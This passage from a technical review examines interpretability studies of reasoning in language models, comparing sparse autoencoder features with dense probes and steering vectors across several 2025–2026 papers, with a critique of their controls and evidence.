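Yang and colleagues also argue that, since a probe can tell correct steps from incorrect ones, language models must at least partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. Their experiment can't show this, because the encoder reads the finished step. In the train problem, the encoder would read "2.5, so the trip takes 2 hours 50 minutes" before producing its code. A probe that flags this step as wrong may only be detecting an error that is plain to any careful reader. The same problem applies when the probe predicts the first token, because the encoder has already read it.

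The encoder is also a different model from the one that wrote the steps. It started as a copy of Qwen or Llama, but training then changed its weights to make it good at compressing steps. GPT-4 wrote the solutions used to train the GSM8K version. The probe therefore measures how well a small, specially trained model can assess a step after reading it.

This is still useful. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem and weighted each one's vote by its predicted correctness. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised accuracy on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, from 29.67% with ordinary voting to 33.00%. They also used the small Qwen encoder to judge solutions from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Accuracy rose from 86.67% to 90.00% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem, and did not change on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. The small encoder had no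 access to the larger model's activations, so any help it gave came from reading the text.

One could test whether the activations of the model writing the reasoning contain information about the correctness of its next step by leaving that model unchanged and training a probe on its activation at the last token before the step begins. The probe would have to predict whether the step is correct better than a probe that sees only the text so far. The same experiment could compare dense activations with sparse codes fairly if both came from that token and both probes got the same amount of training.

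## Do the features track reasoning or its wording?

Reasoning traces differ from other text in wording as well as content. They often use phrases such as "wait" and "let us", so a feature that merely detects one of these phrases will be more active on a reasoning trace than on a news article. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that this could explain many reported reasoning features. Researchers usually find such features by contrastive selection, choosing the ones whose activity differs most between reasoning text and other text. This method alone can't distinguish a feature for doubt from one for the word "wait".

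### Why a sparse code might keep only the cue

Ma and colleagues start from a simple mathematical model, in which the activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that looks the same in every trace. The vector g represents everything else about the reasoning, such as its phrasing and how it breaks a problem into steps. It varies between traces and spreads evenly over k − 1 further directions, with an average squared length of 1. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the two parts.

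The dictionary in this model is ideal: its k directions are perpendicular and are exactly the ones the activation uses, so it could rebuild the activation without error. The code minimises the usual squared error plus sparsity penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, one can solve for each strength separately. If the activation has size x along a direction and the code gives that direction strength z, the loss is (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive x, this is smallest at z = x − λ/2, or at z = 0 if x is smaller than λ/2.

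Suppose the cue has strength 1. The remainder has the same energy (squared length) but is spread over 100 directions at 0.1 each, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. With λ = 0.4, the code subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets anything below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while all 100 parts of the remainder are set to zero and become part of the reconstruction error. A researcher who reads the code therefore sees only the cue, even though the remainder supplied half of the activation's energy.

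In the theorem, the 100 strengths are random with a typical size of 0.1, so a few of them exceed 0.2. The average energy that survives is at most

b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example u is 2, which gives a bound of 5.4% of the remainder's energy (the exact value is about 1.2%). With 400 directions instead of 100, u is 4 and the bound falls below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK codes. If a TopK code keeps 11 features in the example with equal strengths, it keeps the cue and ten of the 100 other directions, or a tenth of the remainder's energy. Unlike in absorption, no other feature picks up what the code has lost.

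The proof assumes that nothing in the remainder stays the same from trace to trace. If backtracking had its own direction at strength 1, whatever the wording, the code would keep that direction at 0.8 too. So the theorem shows that sparsity favours concentrated patterns over scattered ones, but not which kind reasoning is. Ward and colleagues found a direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack, which suggests that some reasoning may be concentrated. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only to motivate their experiments.

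The example also gives only limited support to dense methods. The dense activation contains the whole remainder, but the remainder averages to zero over many traces. Subtracting the average activation on other text from the average on reasoning text therefore again leaves mostly the cue.

### Inserting the words into other text

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it is reliably active on reasoning text and much less active on other text, stays inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. In the train problem, a doubt feature would have to be active on "Wait, is 2.5 hours really 2 hours 50 minutes?", inactive on "Wait on platform 2", and active on "2.5 hours can't be 2 hours 50 minutes".

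The tests covered 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning text and ranking method, using six open models. They included the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues built for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. The reasoning text came from traces for either difficult mathematics problems or general questions, and the comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The tests used 1,000 texts of each kind, cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest strength in each text.

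They ranked the features mainly by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They kept the top 100 features in each case as candidates.

For each candidate, they then looked up the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. A typical insertion was three tokens in a 64-token passage. They compared 500 changed passages with 500 unchanged ones, tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, and kept the largest effect for each feature. These are some of the results, as percentages of the candidates:

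| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large effect | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

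In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect from the inserted tokens, and 23–66% showed a large one. Ma and colleagues report the two Gemma 2 models separately. In those models, as few as 43% of the candidates showed any effect, and only 1–8% showed a large one.

The small effects are probably real, because with 500 passages on each side, chance typically moves d by only about 0.06. But a feature that responds slightly to a word may respond mainly to something else. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the insertions raised the candidates' average strength from 417 to 550, close to their average of 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, still less than half the median of 144 on reasoning text. A few strongly responding features probably account for much of the average.

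I take this as good evidence that contrastive selection picks many features that detect particular words. Another result also supports this. When Ma and colleagues selected features for the Gemma 3 models separately on each of the two kinds of reasoning text, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists. Features for reasoning in general should overlap more, though mathematics and general questions may also call for different kinds of reasoning.

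### Counterexamples from a language model

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each main configuration, 248 in all, and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Gemini saw the tokens and passages that activated a feature most and proposed a hypothesis about what it detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- a false positive, which is text without reasoning that raises the feature above half of its highest strength on the reasoning samples;
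- a false negative, which is a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature, but on which its strength stays below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini could write five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each had worked. It then classified the feature. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. Another 117 features from Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models also failed. Most features took only one or two rounds, so the counterexamples were not hard to find.

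Two features in Gemma-3-4B seem to detect the phrase "First, I need to" rather than reasoning. One was active on "First, I need to catch my breath", and the other was as active on a passage about wiping a table as on a plan for solving a problem. Neither was active on Gemini's solutions to the same problems, which were worded differently.

### How much the tests rule out

The criteria are deliberately strict, and the second stage makes them stricter because a feature can fail on three texts of each kind, written by a model trying to make it fail. Almost any feature, even a useful one, makes some errors. Ma and colleagues do not run the procedure on a widely accepted feature, such as one for French text or Python code, so we don't know how often a good feature would pass.

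Some of the "non-reasoning" texts contain reasoning. In one, the writer assembles a bookshelf, works out which board goes at the bottom and looks for the holes that would identify it. In another, someone hiding from guards plans a route through a ventilation shaft. A feature for planning should be active on both. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. In one original, the writer says they need to examine the numbers and then decides to subtract. The paraphrase gives the same calculation but no longer describes anyone deciding what to do, so a feature that represents planning a solution should be inactive on it.

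The choice of candidate features is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in the later stages of a trace. Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, and the first expression of doubt seldom appears that early in a trace. Many of the features they describe respond to openings such as "To tackle this effectively". They also ranked features by Cohen's d, whereas Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore. Both groups used the same DeepSeek dictionary, but Ma and colleagues' candidates might not include any of Galichin and colleagues' 46 features. The results therefore cast doubt on Ma and colleagues' way of finding features, but they do not show that feature 4395 or feature 61104 is a word detector.

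One could test those 46 features directly, partly by checking when each one is active. A feature that is active at the full stop before "Wait" cannot be detecting that word, because the model hasn't written it yet. It might still detect a phrase that tends to come before "Wait".

Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests concern single features with one meaning each. The tests do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or information that is spread over many features or represented non-linearly. This exception is large because, in a dictionary with 65,536 features, doubt might appear as a pattern across twenty of them, each of which would fail the tests alone. A researcher could train a probe on the whole sparse code to look for such a pattern, then test the probe with the same insertions and paraphrases.

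### When a cue is part of the reasoning

A word such as "wait" can also help cause the reasoning that follows it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this link in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They first keep only features that raise the scores of words typical of a given reasoning strategy, which removes more than 99% of the dictionary. They then rank the remaining features by how well each controls the model. Steering with the chosen features moved models from wrong paths to correct ones and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

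Researchers can therefore find a useful way to control a model by starting from wording. Ma and colleagues accept this, and say that wording can be a genuine part of how a model expresses its reasoning. They object to what people infer from the feature's activity. A feature that makes the model write "Wait" may lead it to check its work, but the feature's activity in a trace is poor evidence that the model has detected a mistake.

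A model can also use more deliberative wording while its work gets worse. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed feature 28634, one of the three most active features in their reasoning model, the model wrote longer outputs with more language about its own thinking, and its formal output deteriorated.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment. They strengthened each of the three top-ranked features of Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, using the same formula and strength (γ = 2) as Galichin and colleagues.

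| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Their abstract calls these "minimal changes", which understates them. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment has no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so the drop may come from the size of the steering vector rather than its direction. It also uses a different model from the one Galichin and colleagues used when they reported small gains, so it neither confirms nor refutes those gains. Ma and colleagues say that steering results are not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

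### Dictionaries for whole passages

Wang and colleagues take up Ma and colleagues' criticism and argue that the problem lies in training dictionaries on single tokens. Their alternative, the chunk-level SAE, encodes the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. For each chunk A they also take the next chunk B of the same document, and they run the language model on the two separately, so that the activations for A contain no information about B. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations and ŷ(μ) is what the SAE returns for input μ, the main training losses are:

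- Mean-Chunk, which rebuilds its own input: ‖ŷ(μ_A) − μ_A‖²
- Cross-Chunk, which predicts the neighbour: ½‖ŷ(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ½‖ŷ(μ_B) − μ_A‖²

In a third version, Joint-Chunk, the whole dictionary reconstructs the input, and its first half must also predict the neighbouring passage. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but use different words, so this prediction should favour features that represent content.

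Averaging should weaken isolated cues. If a direction for "wait" has strength 1 at a single token of a 100-token chunk, it contributes only 0.01 to the average. A direction with strength 0.5 throughout the chunk contributes 0.5, so it is much more likely to be kept under the limit on active features. Averaging also makes the dictionary less precise about when something occurs. Step 3 of the train problem is shorter than the smallest chunk, and a feature that describes a whole chunk can't show which sentence triggered the doubt.

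The Mean-Chunk design raised the share of features with a stable meaning beyond surface patterns from 17.2% to 34.8%. With 1,000 features checked in each dictionary, the difference is far too large to be chance. But any stable concept or function counted, so the result doesn't show how many of the additional features concern reasoning.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test for reasoning, with five relations including planning, backtracking and induction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, wrote 500 passages for each relation. They used 400 of each set to choose one feature for that relation and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's detection cutoff so that at most 5% of unrelated Pile documents would pass it. DeepSeek then rewrote each test passage twice, once to keep the relation but remove the cue words, and once to keep cue words but remove the relation.

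The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages that contained no cue words. Both token-level dictionaries detected under 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate they were allowed on unrelated text. The second of these, Temporal, is trained to give neighbouring tokens similar codes. These results support Ma and colleagues' criticism of token-level features and suggest that a sparse feature can track more than cue words.

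The comparison is harder on the token-level dictionaries, however. The rewrites without the relation deliberately included words that had activated the two token-level features, and the rewrites without cues removed such words. Neither set of rewrites was designed this way around words that activate the Mean-Chunk feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the baselines' trigger words, and defend it as a realistic model of searching for reasoning that lacks obvious cues. That is a reasonable aim for a search tool, but a fair comparison of what the features represent would treat every feature's trigger words the same way.

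Backtracking is also the example they highlight. Their overall score averages two rates across all five relations. The first is how often a feature detects the relation when the cues are absent, and the second is how often it stays inactive when the cues appear without the relation. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never activated would score 50%, since it would miss every relation but never respond to cues alone. The Joint-Chunk features score only 9 to 14 points above that.

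Part of the gap comes from how the features are scored. A token-level feature counts as detecting a passage if it is strong enough at any one of several hundred tokens, so a stray cue anywhere in the passage can trigger a detection. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, BatchTopK's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, while the rate at which it correctly ignored mere cues rose by 24 points.

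### Reading about backtracking and doing it

All of these dictionaries describe Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which is a base model, not a reasoning model. The model also read the passages rather than writing them, and they were stories in which, for example, someone finds a route blocked and tries another. The Mean-Chunk feature therefore shows that the model's activations distinguish a story about a change of plan from other stories. The experiment doesn't test whether a reasoning model uses the same feature when it doubts its own arithmetic, or whether the feature causes backtracking.

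The reasoning test also has no dense baseline, though Wang and colleagues include one for two other tasks. In a retrieval task, each method had to match passages from the same document that had few words in common, choosing from 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk placed the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time and Temporal 64.1%, and the plot includes a line for the dense activations. For predicting the neighbouring chunk, a dense network explained 67.7% of the variance and the first half of the Joint-Chunk dictionary explained 67.0%, so the sparse code lost almost nothing that the dense network could use for that task.

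The evidence on detecting reasoning lacks a comparison with a probe on the average dense activation, trained on the same 400 passages and tested on the same rewrites. The Mean-Chunk code is calculated from that average, so it can't contain more information about backtracking than the average does. If the probe also reached 66%, the improvement over token-level features would come from averaging, and sparsity would add only a readable name. Yang and colleagues point out that token-level features are at a disadvantage when a property belongs to a whole step. A dense vector taken from one token might have the same disadvantage.

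### Good reasoning or a finished answer

One way to avoid cues such as "wait" is to compare good reasoning with bad reasoning, since both kinds of trace use the same phrases. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using solutions from reinforcement learning that a program had already given rewards. They trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. They used the rewards only to choose these solutions.

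Nagilla and colleagues measured the separation between groups of solutions with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap completely and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The full sparse code scored 0.005. The score rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that separated the groups best and plotted those in two dimensions, but a high score was almost guaranteed because they had chosen the features for their ability to separate these same solutions.

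They then tested whether activations are needed to tell good solutions from bad ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one (guessing gives 0.5). A simple classifier that only counts words and phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another reached 0.70 using only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it contained a boxed final answer. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, against 69% of the bad ones. The good solutions were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453.

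Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects solution completeness, or whether the model produced a finished, well-formed answer. I think their evidence better supports the broader claim that the text alone separates the groups. The score of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and the word-counting classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and formatting words. The groups' vocabulary must therefore differ in other ways too, perhaps because the types of problem differ.

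A public SAE trained on ordinary text showed almost no separation on the same solutions, even when the researchers selected its 50 best features (0.02). They took this as a sign that their own SAE had fitted this particular data set. They note that they would still need to train an SAE the same way on unfiltered solutions to find out what the reward contributed. All results come from single runs.

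They did not train a classifier on the dense activations or on the full sparse code, so their results can't show whether either contains information about reasoning quality beyond what is in the text. A better test would use pairs of complete solutions to the same problem, similar in length, where one is right and the other contains a mistake. A feature or a dense probe would then have to beat the word-counting classifier on unseen problems.

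## Changing features and dense directions to test what they cause

A feature can separate good solutions from bad ones without helping to produce either, just as a word count can. To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. The same experiment works for any dense direction, so researchers can compare sparse features and dense directions fairly directly.

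### Three operations on an activation

With the reconstruction error e included, a dictionary describes an activation exactly:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

There are three common ways to change feature i:

- Ablation removes it: x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ
- Patching gives it the strength fᵢ* that it had in another run: x′ = x + (fᵢ* − fᵢ)dᵢ
- Steering pushes the activation along its direction: x′ = x + γ fᵢᵐᵃˣ dᵢ

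Galichin and colleagues used the last formula, where fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the feature's highest strength in a sample and γ scales the push. If feature 3 has strength 2 at some token and a maximum of 5, ablation moves the activation by a distance of 2, and steering with γ = 2 moves it by 10. The same three operations work for a dense direction w of length 1, with w·x as its strength.

Some researchers edit the sparse code and then decode it, which gives the same result only if they add the reconstruction error e back afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this when they clamp a feature (set it to a fixed strength). In the earlier toy example, a later layer receives 3 from the activation (1.2, 1.7), all of it from e. If the experimenter removes feature 3 and keeps e, that layer still receives 3, so the feature has no effect on it. If the experimenter leaves out e, the layer receives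 0, and the change is wrongly attributed to feature 3.

### What a change in the output can show

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary. If the model no longer writes "Wait" when feature 3 is removed at the full stop after "12:30", the feature was necessary for that word in that context. If the model still writes "Wait", the feature may have contributed anyway, because another feature can carry the same information or later layers can compensate.

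Patching can test whether a feature is sufficient. Suppose that in a second trace the model makes the same slip but goes straight to its answer. The experimenter sets feature 3 to the strength it had in the first trace. If the model now doubts its result, the feature was enough to trigger the doubt, given everything else in the second run. It may not be enough in other settings. For example, the direction that Ward and colleagues found makes a reasoning model backtrack but does not do so in the base model.

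Steering gives weaker evidence about what the model normally does, since strong steering may produce a behaviour through an unusual mechanism. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that write a backtracking word such as "Wait" after at least half of the answers they propose in the middle of a trace, but after only about 2% or less of their final answers. The experimenters steered at the single token that marks a proposed answer, using one dense direction for confidence and another for commitment to an answer. Both changed the probability of a backtracking word, although the directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 near the best layer for the confidence direction. We therefore can't tell from successful steering which of the two, if either, the model relies on when it backtracks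 without steering.

Adding a large vector can also take the activation outside the range that later layers were trained on. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The sum has length 14.1. The normalisation step before the next layer divides by this length, which shrinks the original activation to 71% of its usual strength. The model might then reason badly whichever direction the experimenter chose, so a drop in accuracy such as the one Ma and colleagues saw would be weak evidence about the feature.

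A causal claim about a feature needs three controls. The first is to change random features instead, moving the activation as far as the tested feature does and at the same tokens. For ablation, these features must be active at those tokens, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The second is to make a change of equal size along a dense direction, such as the difference between two average activations. This shows whether the dictionary contributed anything that a simpler method would have missed. The third is to measure general damage to the model, for example by its loss on unrelated text or its accuracy on problems that don't call for the behaviour. Few studies of reasoning include all three.

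### Swapping features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched features from chain-of-thought prompts, which put three worked solutions before the problem, into plain prompts containing only the problem. They used two base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, and up to 1,000 problems from GSM8K. They trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt, using residual stream activations at layer 2 on the last token of the prompt.

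To patch, they replaced K strengths in the plain prompt's code with those from the chain-of-thought prompt, decoded the result and let the model continue. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, baseline)

They ranked features by how much their strengths differed between the two prompts, then swapped the top K, raising K from 2 to 128 to produce a "patch curve". As a control, they swapped K randomly chosen features.

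In Pythia-2.8B, swapping two features from the smaller of two dictionaries gave a gain of more than 2.5. If the logarithms are natural, this makes the correct answer about 12 times as likely. The gain fell to around 1.8 as more features were swapped. With the larger dictionary, it started above 3.2 and settled near 2.4. In Pythia-70M, the swaps did not help reliably and often hurt, with losses of up to about 8 for the smaller dictionary. Chen, Plaat and van Stein call this difference between the models a scale threshold in their preprint, but two models can show only a contrast between two scales, which is how they describe it in the AAAI conference version (2026).

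Surprisingly, the random swaps in the larger model often raised the probability of the correct answer more than swapping the top-ranked features did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, so much of it lies outside the highest-ranked ones.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out less interesting explanations. Chen and colleagues in one place describe the random features as a sample from the full dictionary, which has at least 10,240 features for Pythia-2.8B. If about 100 were active for each prompt, 20 random picks would include, on average, fewer than one feature active for either prompt, so most random swaps would replace zero with zero. Elsewhere they describe the random picks as features that the chain-of-thought prompt had activated, which would make the comparison more informative.

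As described, the method also decodes the code without restoring the reconstruction error, so part of the gain could come from the decoding itself. A curve that is highest at K = 2 and then declines fits this explanation, and one could test it by decoding the plain prompt's code with no swap. Also, if each prompt's code came from its own dictionary, feature 500 in one had no connection with feature 500 in the other, and the ranking by difference was itself close to random.

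The experiment also provides little evidence about stages of reasoning, because the patched activation comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The patch transfers the effect of having read three worked solutions from one run to another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they patched only the final token and did not trace effects through the reasoning. They present their results as evidence that chain-of-thought prompting makes a larger model's reasoning more faithful, which seems too strong. The random baseline is still valuable, because without it the top-ranked features would have seemed more important than other features.

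### Dense directions made from averages

A common way to make a dense steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for several behaviours of reasoning models, including backtracking and expressing uncertainty. They collected traces for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences. For each behaviour and layer they computed

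u = (average activation where the behaviour occurs) − (average activation over the whole dataset)

The first average includes the token just before the labelled passage, since that token's activation produces the passage's first word. Each vector was then scaled to the length of the average activation at the same layer.

To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the model's prediction of the next token. Measuring this directly requires a separate run for every candidate, so they used attribution patching, a linear approximation:

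ΔL ≈ u · (∂L/∂x)

Here L measures the model's output, and the gradient gives L's response to small changes in the activation. One backward pass gives the estimate for all layers. The approximation is reliable for small changes, but a vector as long as the average activation is not a small change, so the estimate is better for shortlisting layers than for measuring effects. The estimates peaked in the middle layers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 and avoided the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular tokens.

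On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and the testing of examples, and subtracting them reduced these behaviours. The pattern held for three distilled models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These opposite effects are hard to explain as general damage to the model, which would be more likely to disrupt the text in both cases. But the main comparison is only with the unsteered model. Measuring how much of the effect depends on the vectors' exact direction would also require a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

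A difference between averages can also mix several concepts. Suppose a model represents doubt along (1, 0) and "a number came just before" along (0, 1). If 10% of all tokens involve doubt and 30% follow a number, the overall average is (0.1, 0.3). If 80% of the doubt tokens follow a number, their average is (1, 0.8). The difference is (0.9, 0.5), so steering with it pushes the model towards doubt and also towards behaving as though it had just written a number. A dictionary that had learned a separate feature for each would avoid this.

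Some of these dense vectors do more than promote particular words. Ward and colleagues multiplied their backtracking vectors by the final matrix to see which words each vector promotes directly. The vectors derived from the base model did not promote backtracking words, yet they made the reasoning model backtrack, so their effect must depend on what later layers do with them. Vectors from later layers did promote such words, but they steered less well.

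In their follow-up, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues used a small SAE to choose which dense vector steers the base model. They trained these vectors, at about 37% of the model's depth, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, and a small network set how strongly to apply each vector. On held-out text, the vectors for models trained by reinforcement learning reached a much lower loss than those for distilled models, which agrees with the accuracy gains described earlier. Among the distilled models, the two smallest gained essentially nothing, while those with 14 and 32 billion parameters closed 15–20% of the gap between the base and reasoning models.

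The test with randomly chosen categories also serves as a control. The model still received trained vectors, but the results were much weaker, so a general effect of steering can't explain the benefit.

### Sparse features for reasoning strategies

Fang and colleagues' *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* makes the strongest case for sparse features in this area. The paper compares them with difference-of-means vectors for five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method and trying out assumptions. It uses TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features and k = 50 for the last layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B.

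They first multiplied every feature's direction by the final matrix to find the ten words it favoured most. They kept a feature if at least two of those words were typical of a strategy, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking. This left 143 features for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen. They then steered with each one on 50 validation traces and chose the feature that most often increased the use of the strategy. They started with a steering strength of 15 and lowered it until the model stopped repeating itself.

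In the test, each method steered 512 tokens of a partly written trace. Three language models then judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more often than the unsteered text. The table gives the average success rate across strategies and models on mathematics (AIME) and science (GPQA).

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of the strategy's keywords | 0.41 | 0.49 |
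| Insert a written instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The SAE features did better than the dense vectors overall, though two of the four backtracking comparisons were nearly ties (0.69 against 0.67, and 0.81 against 0.80). Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the dictionary, which they say separates strategies that the average differences mix together.

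The selection procedure could also explain some of the advantage. For each strategy, it tried many features and kept the one that did best on a version of the final test, whereas the dense method supplied one vector. A fairer comparison would give the dense method a similar number of candidates, for example from different layers or sets of traces.

It is also hard to know what score an ineffective intervention would get, because the study did not test steering with random features. The judge counts how often a strategy occurs in the steered and unsteered texts, and an intervention succeeds if the steered count is higher. Any disturbance makes the two texts diverge, and sometimes the steered one will contain more backtracking by chance, so a score of 0.41 might reflect no real control. The closest comparison in the study is a set of features chosen with Galichin and colleagues' ReasonScore.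 Of these, 33% controlled a strategy in the Llama model and 27% in Qwen, compared with 61% and 52% of the features that passed the word test.

Fang and colleagues argue that their features do more than promote keywords, because raising the keyword scores directly worked much less well. In one example, raising the scores made the model write "another value" and carry on as before, while the SAE feature made it look for a different approach. However, a vector added after the last layer mainly shifts the scores of all tokens by fixed amounts, so it is still a way of promoting words, though a more refined one that can favour hundreds of suitable words instead of five. Their test on other layers of Qwen3-8B is better evidence. Features from layers beyond the twentieth steered about equally well, and many layers remain after that point that can turn the added vector into a change of approach.

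They also tried to correct wrong answers by adding "wait" to the end of the reasoning and using a small trained network to choose one of 15 features to steer the continuation. For the Llama model on MATH-500, this corrected 33% of the wrong answers, compared with 21% for "wait" alone and 22% for dense vectors. On AIME 2025, the figures were 6%, 1% and 2%. The reported gain of seven percentage points is an average over such tests. Because every answer in the sample was already wrong, the experiment can't measure how many correct answers the same steering would have made wrong.

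Subtracting a feature comes closer to testing whether a behavior depends on it. When Fang and colleagues subtracted the verification feature throughout the Llama model's solutions to AIME 2024, verification attempts fell from 13 to 9 per solution, so most verification remained, and the reasoning became 14% shorter. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30, which is too small to interpret.

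### Steering the full DeepSeek R1

Nearly all of this work uses models with at most 32 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, by the interpretability tools company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for the original DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and reported two oddities.

Steering R1 from the first token of its chain of thought failed. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces start with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. R1's activations offer some support for this, because tokens with unusually large activations normally appear at the very start of a response, but in R1 they appeared towards the end of the opening. An intervention may therefore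 have no effect only because it was applied too early.

The second oddity is that strengthening some of R1's features beyond a certain point returned the model to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only at still higher strengths. In most models, strengthening a feature for dogs makes the text more and more about dogs until it turns incoherent. In R1, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened the model's thinking only within a middle range of strengths, so an experimenter who tried a single high strength could wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

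Goodfire proposes that reasoning models detect when something has disturbed their activations and correct course, as they do when an approach to a problem fails. If so, steering would be a less reliable test of what a feature causes in these models. But Goodfire has not studied either effect systematically, and its examples don't show that the model detects anything. To test this, one could steer a feature strongly enough to change the model's behaviour, then add random vectors of increasing length. If the original behaviour returned, the size of the disturbance would be responsible, not the feature.

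### AxBench and the replies to it

The most influential direct comparison of sparse and dense methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which does not involve reasoning. It tested the methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per test from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. Each method was used to detect a concept in a text and, separately, to make the model include the concept in answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any rating is low.

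| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

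Difference-of-means vectors beat SAE features on both tasks, winning 58.7% of the comparisons on steering. But both methods scored poorly on a scale that goes up to 2. The gap between these two methods and ReFT-r1 is larger. ReFT-r1 is also a single dense direction, but Wu and colleagues trained it to produce the concept. With every steering method, larger pushes made the model worse at following instructions.

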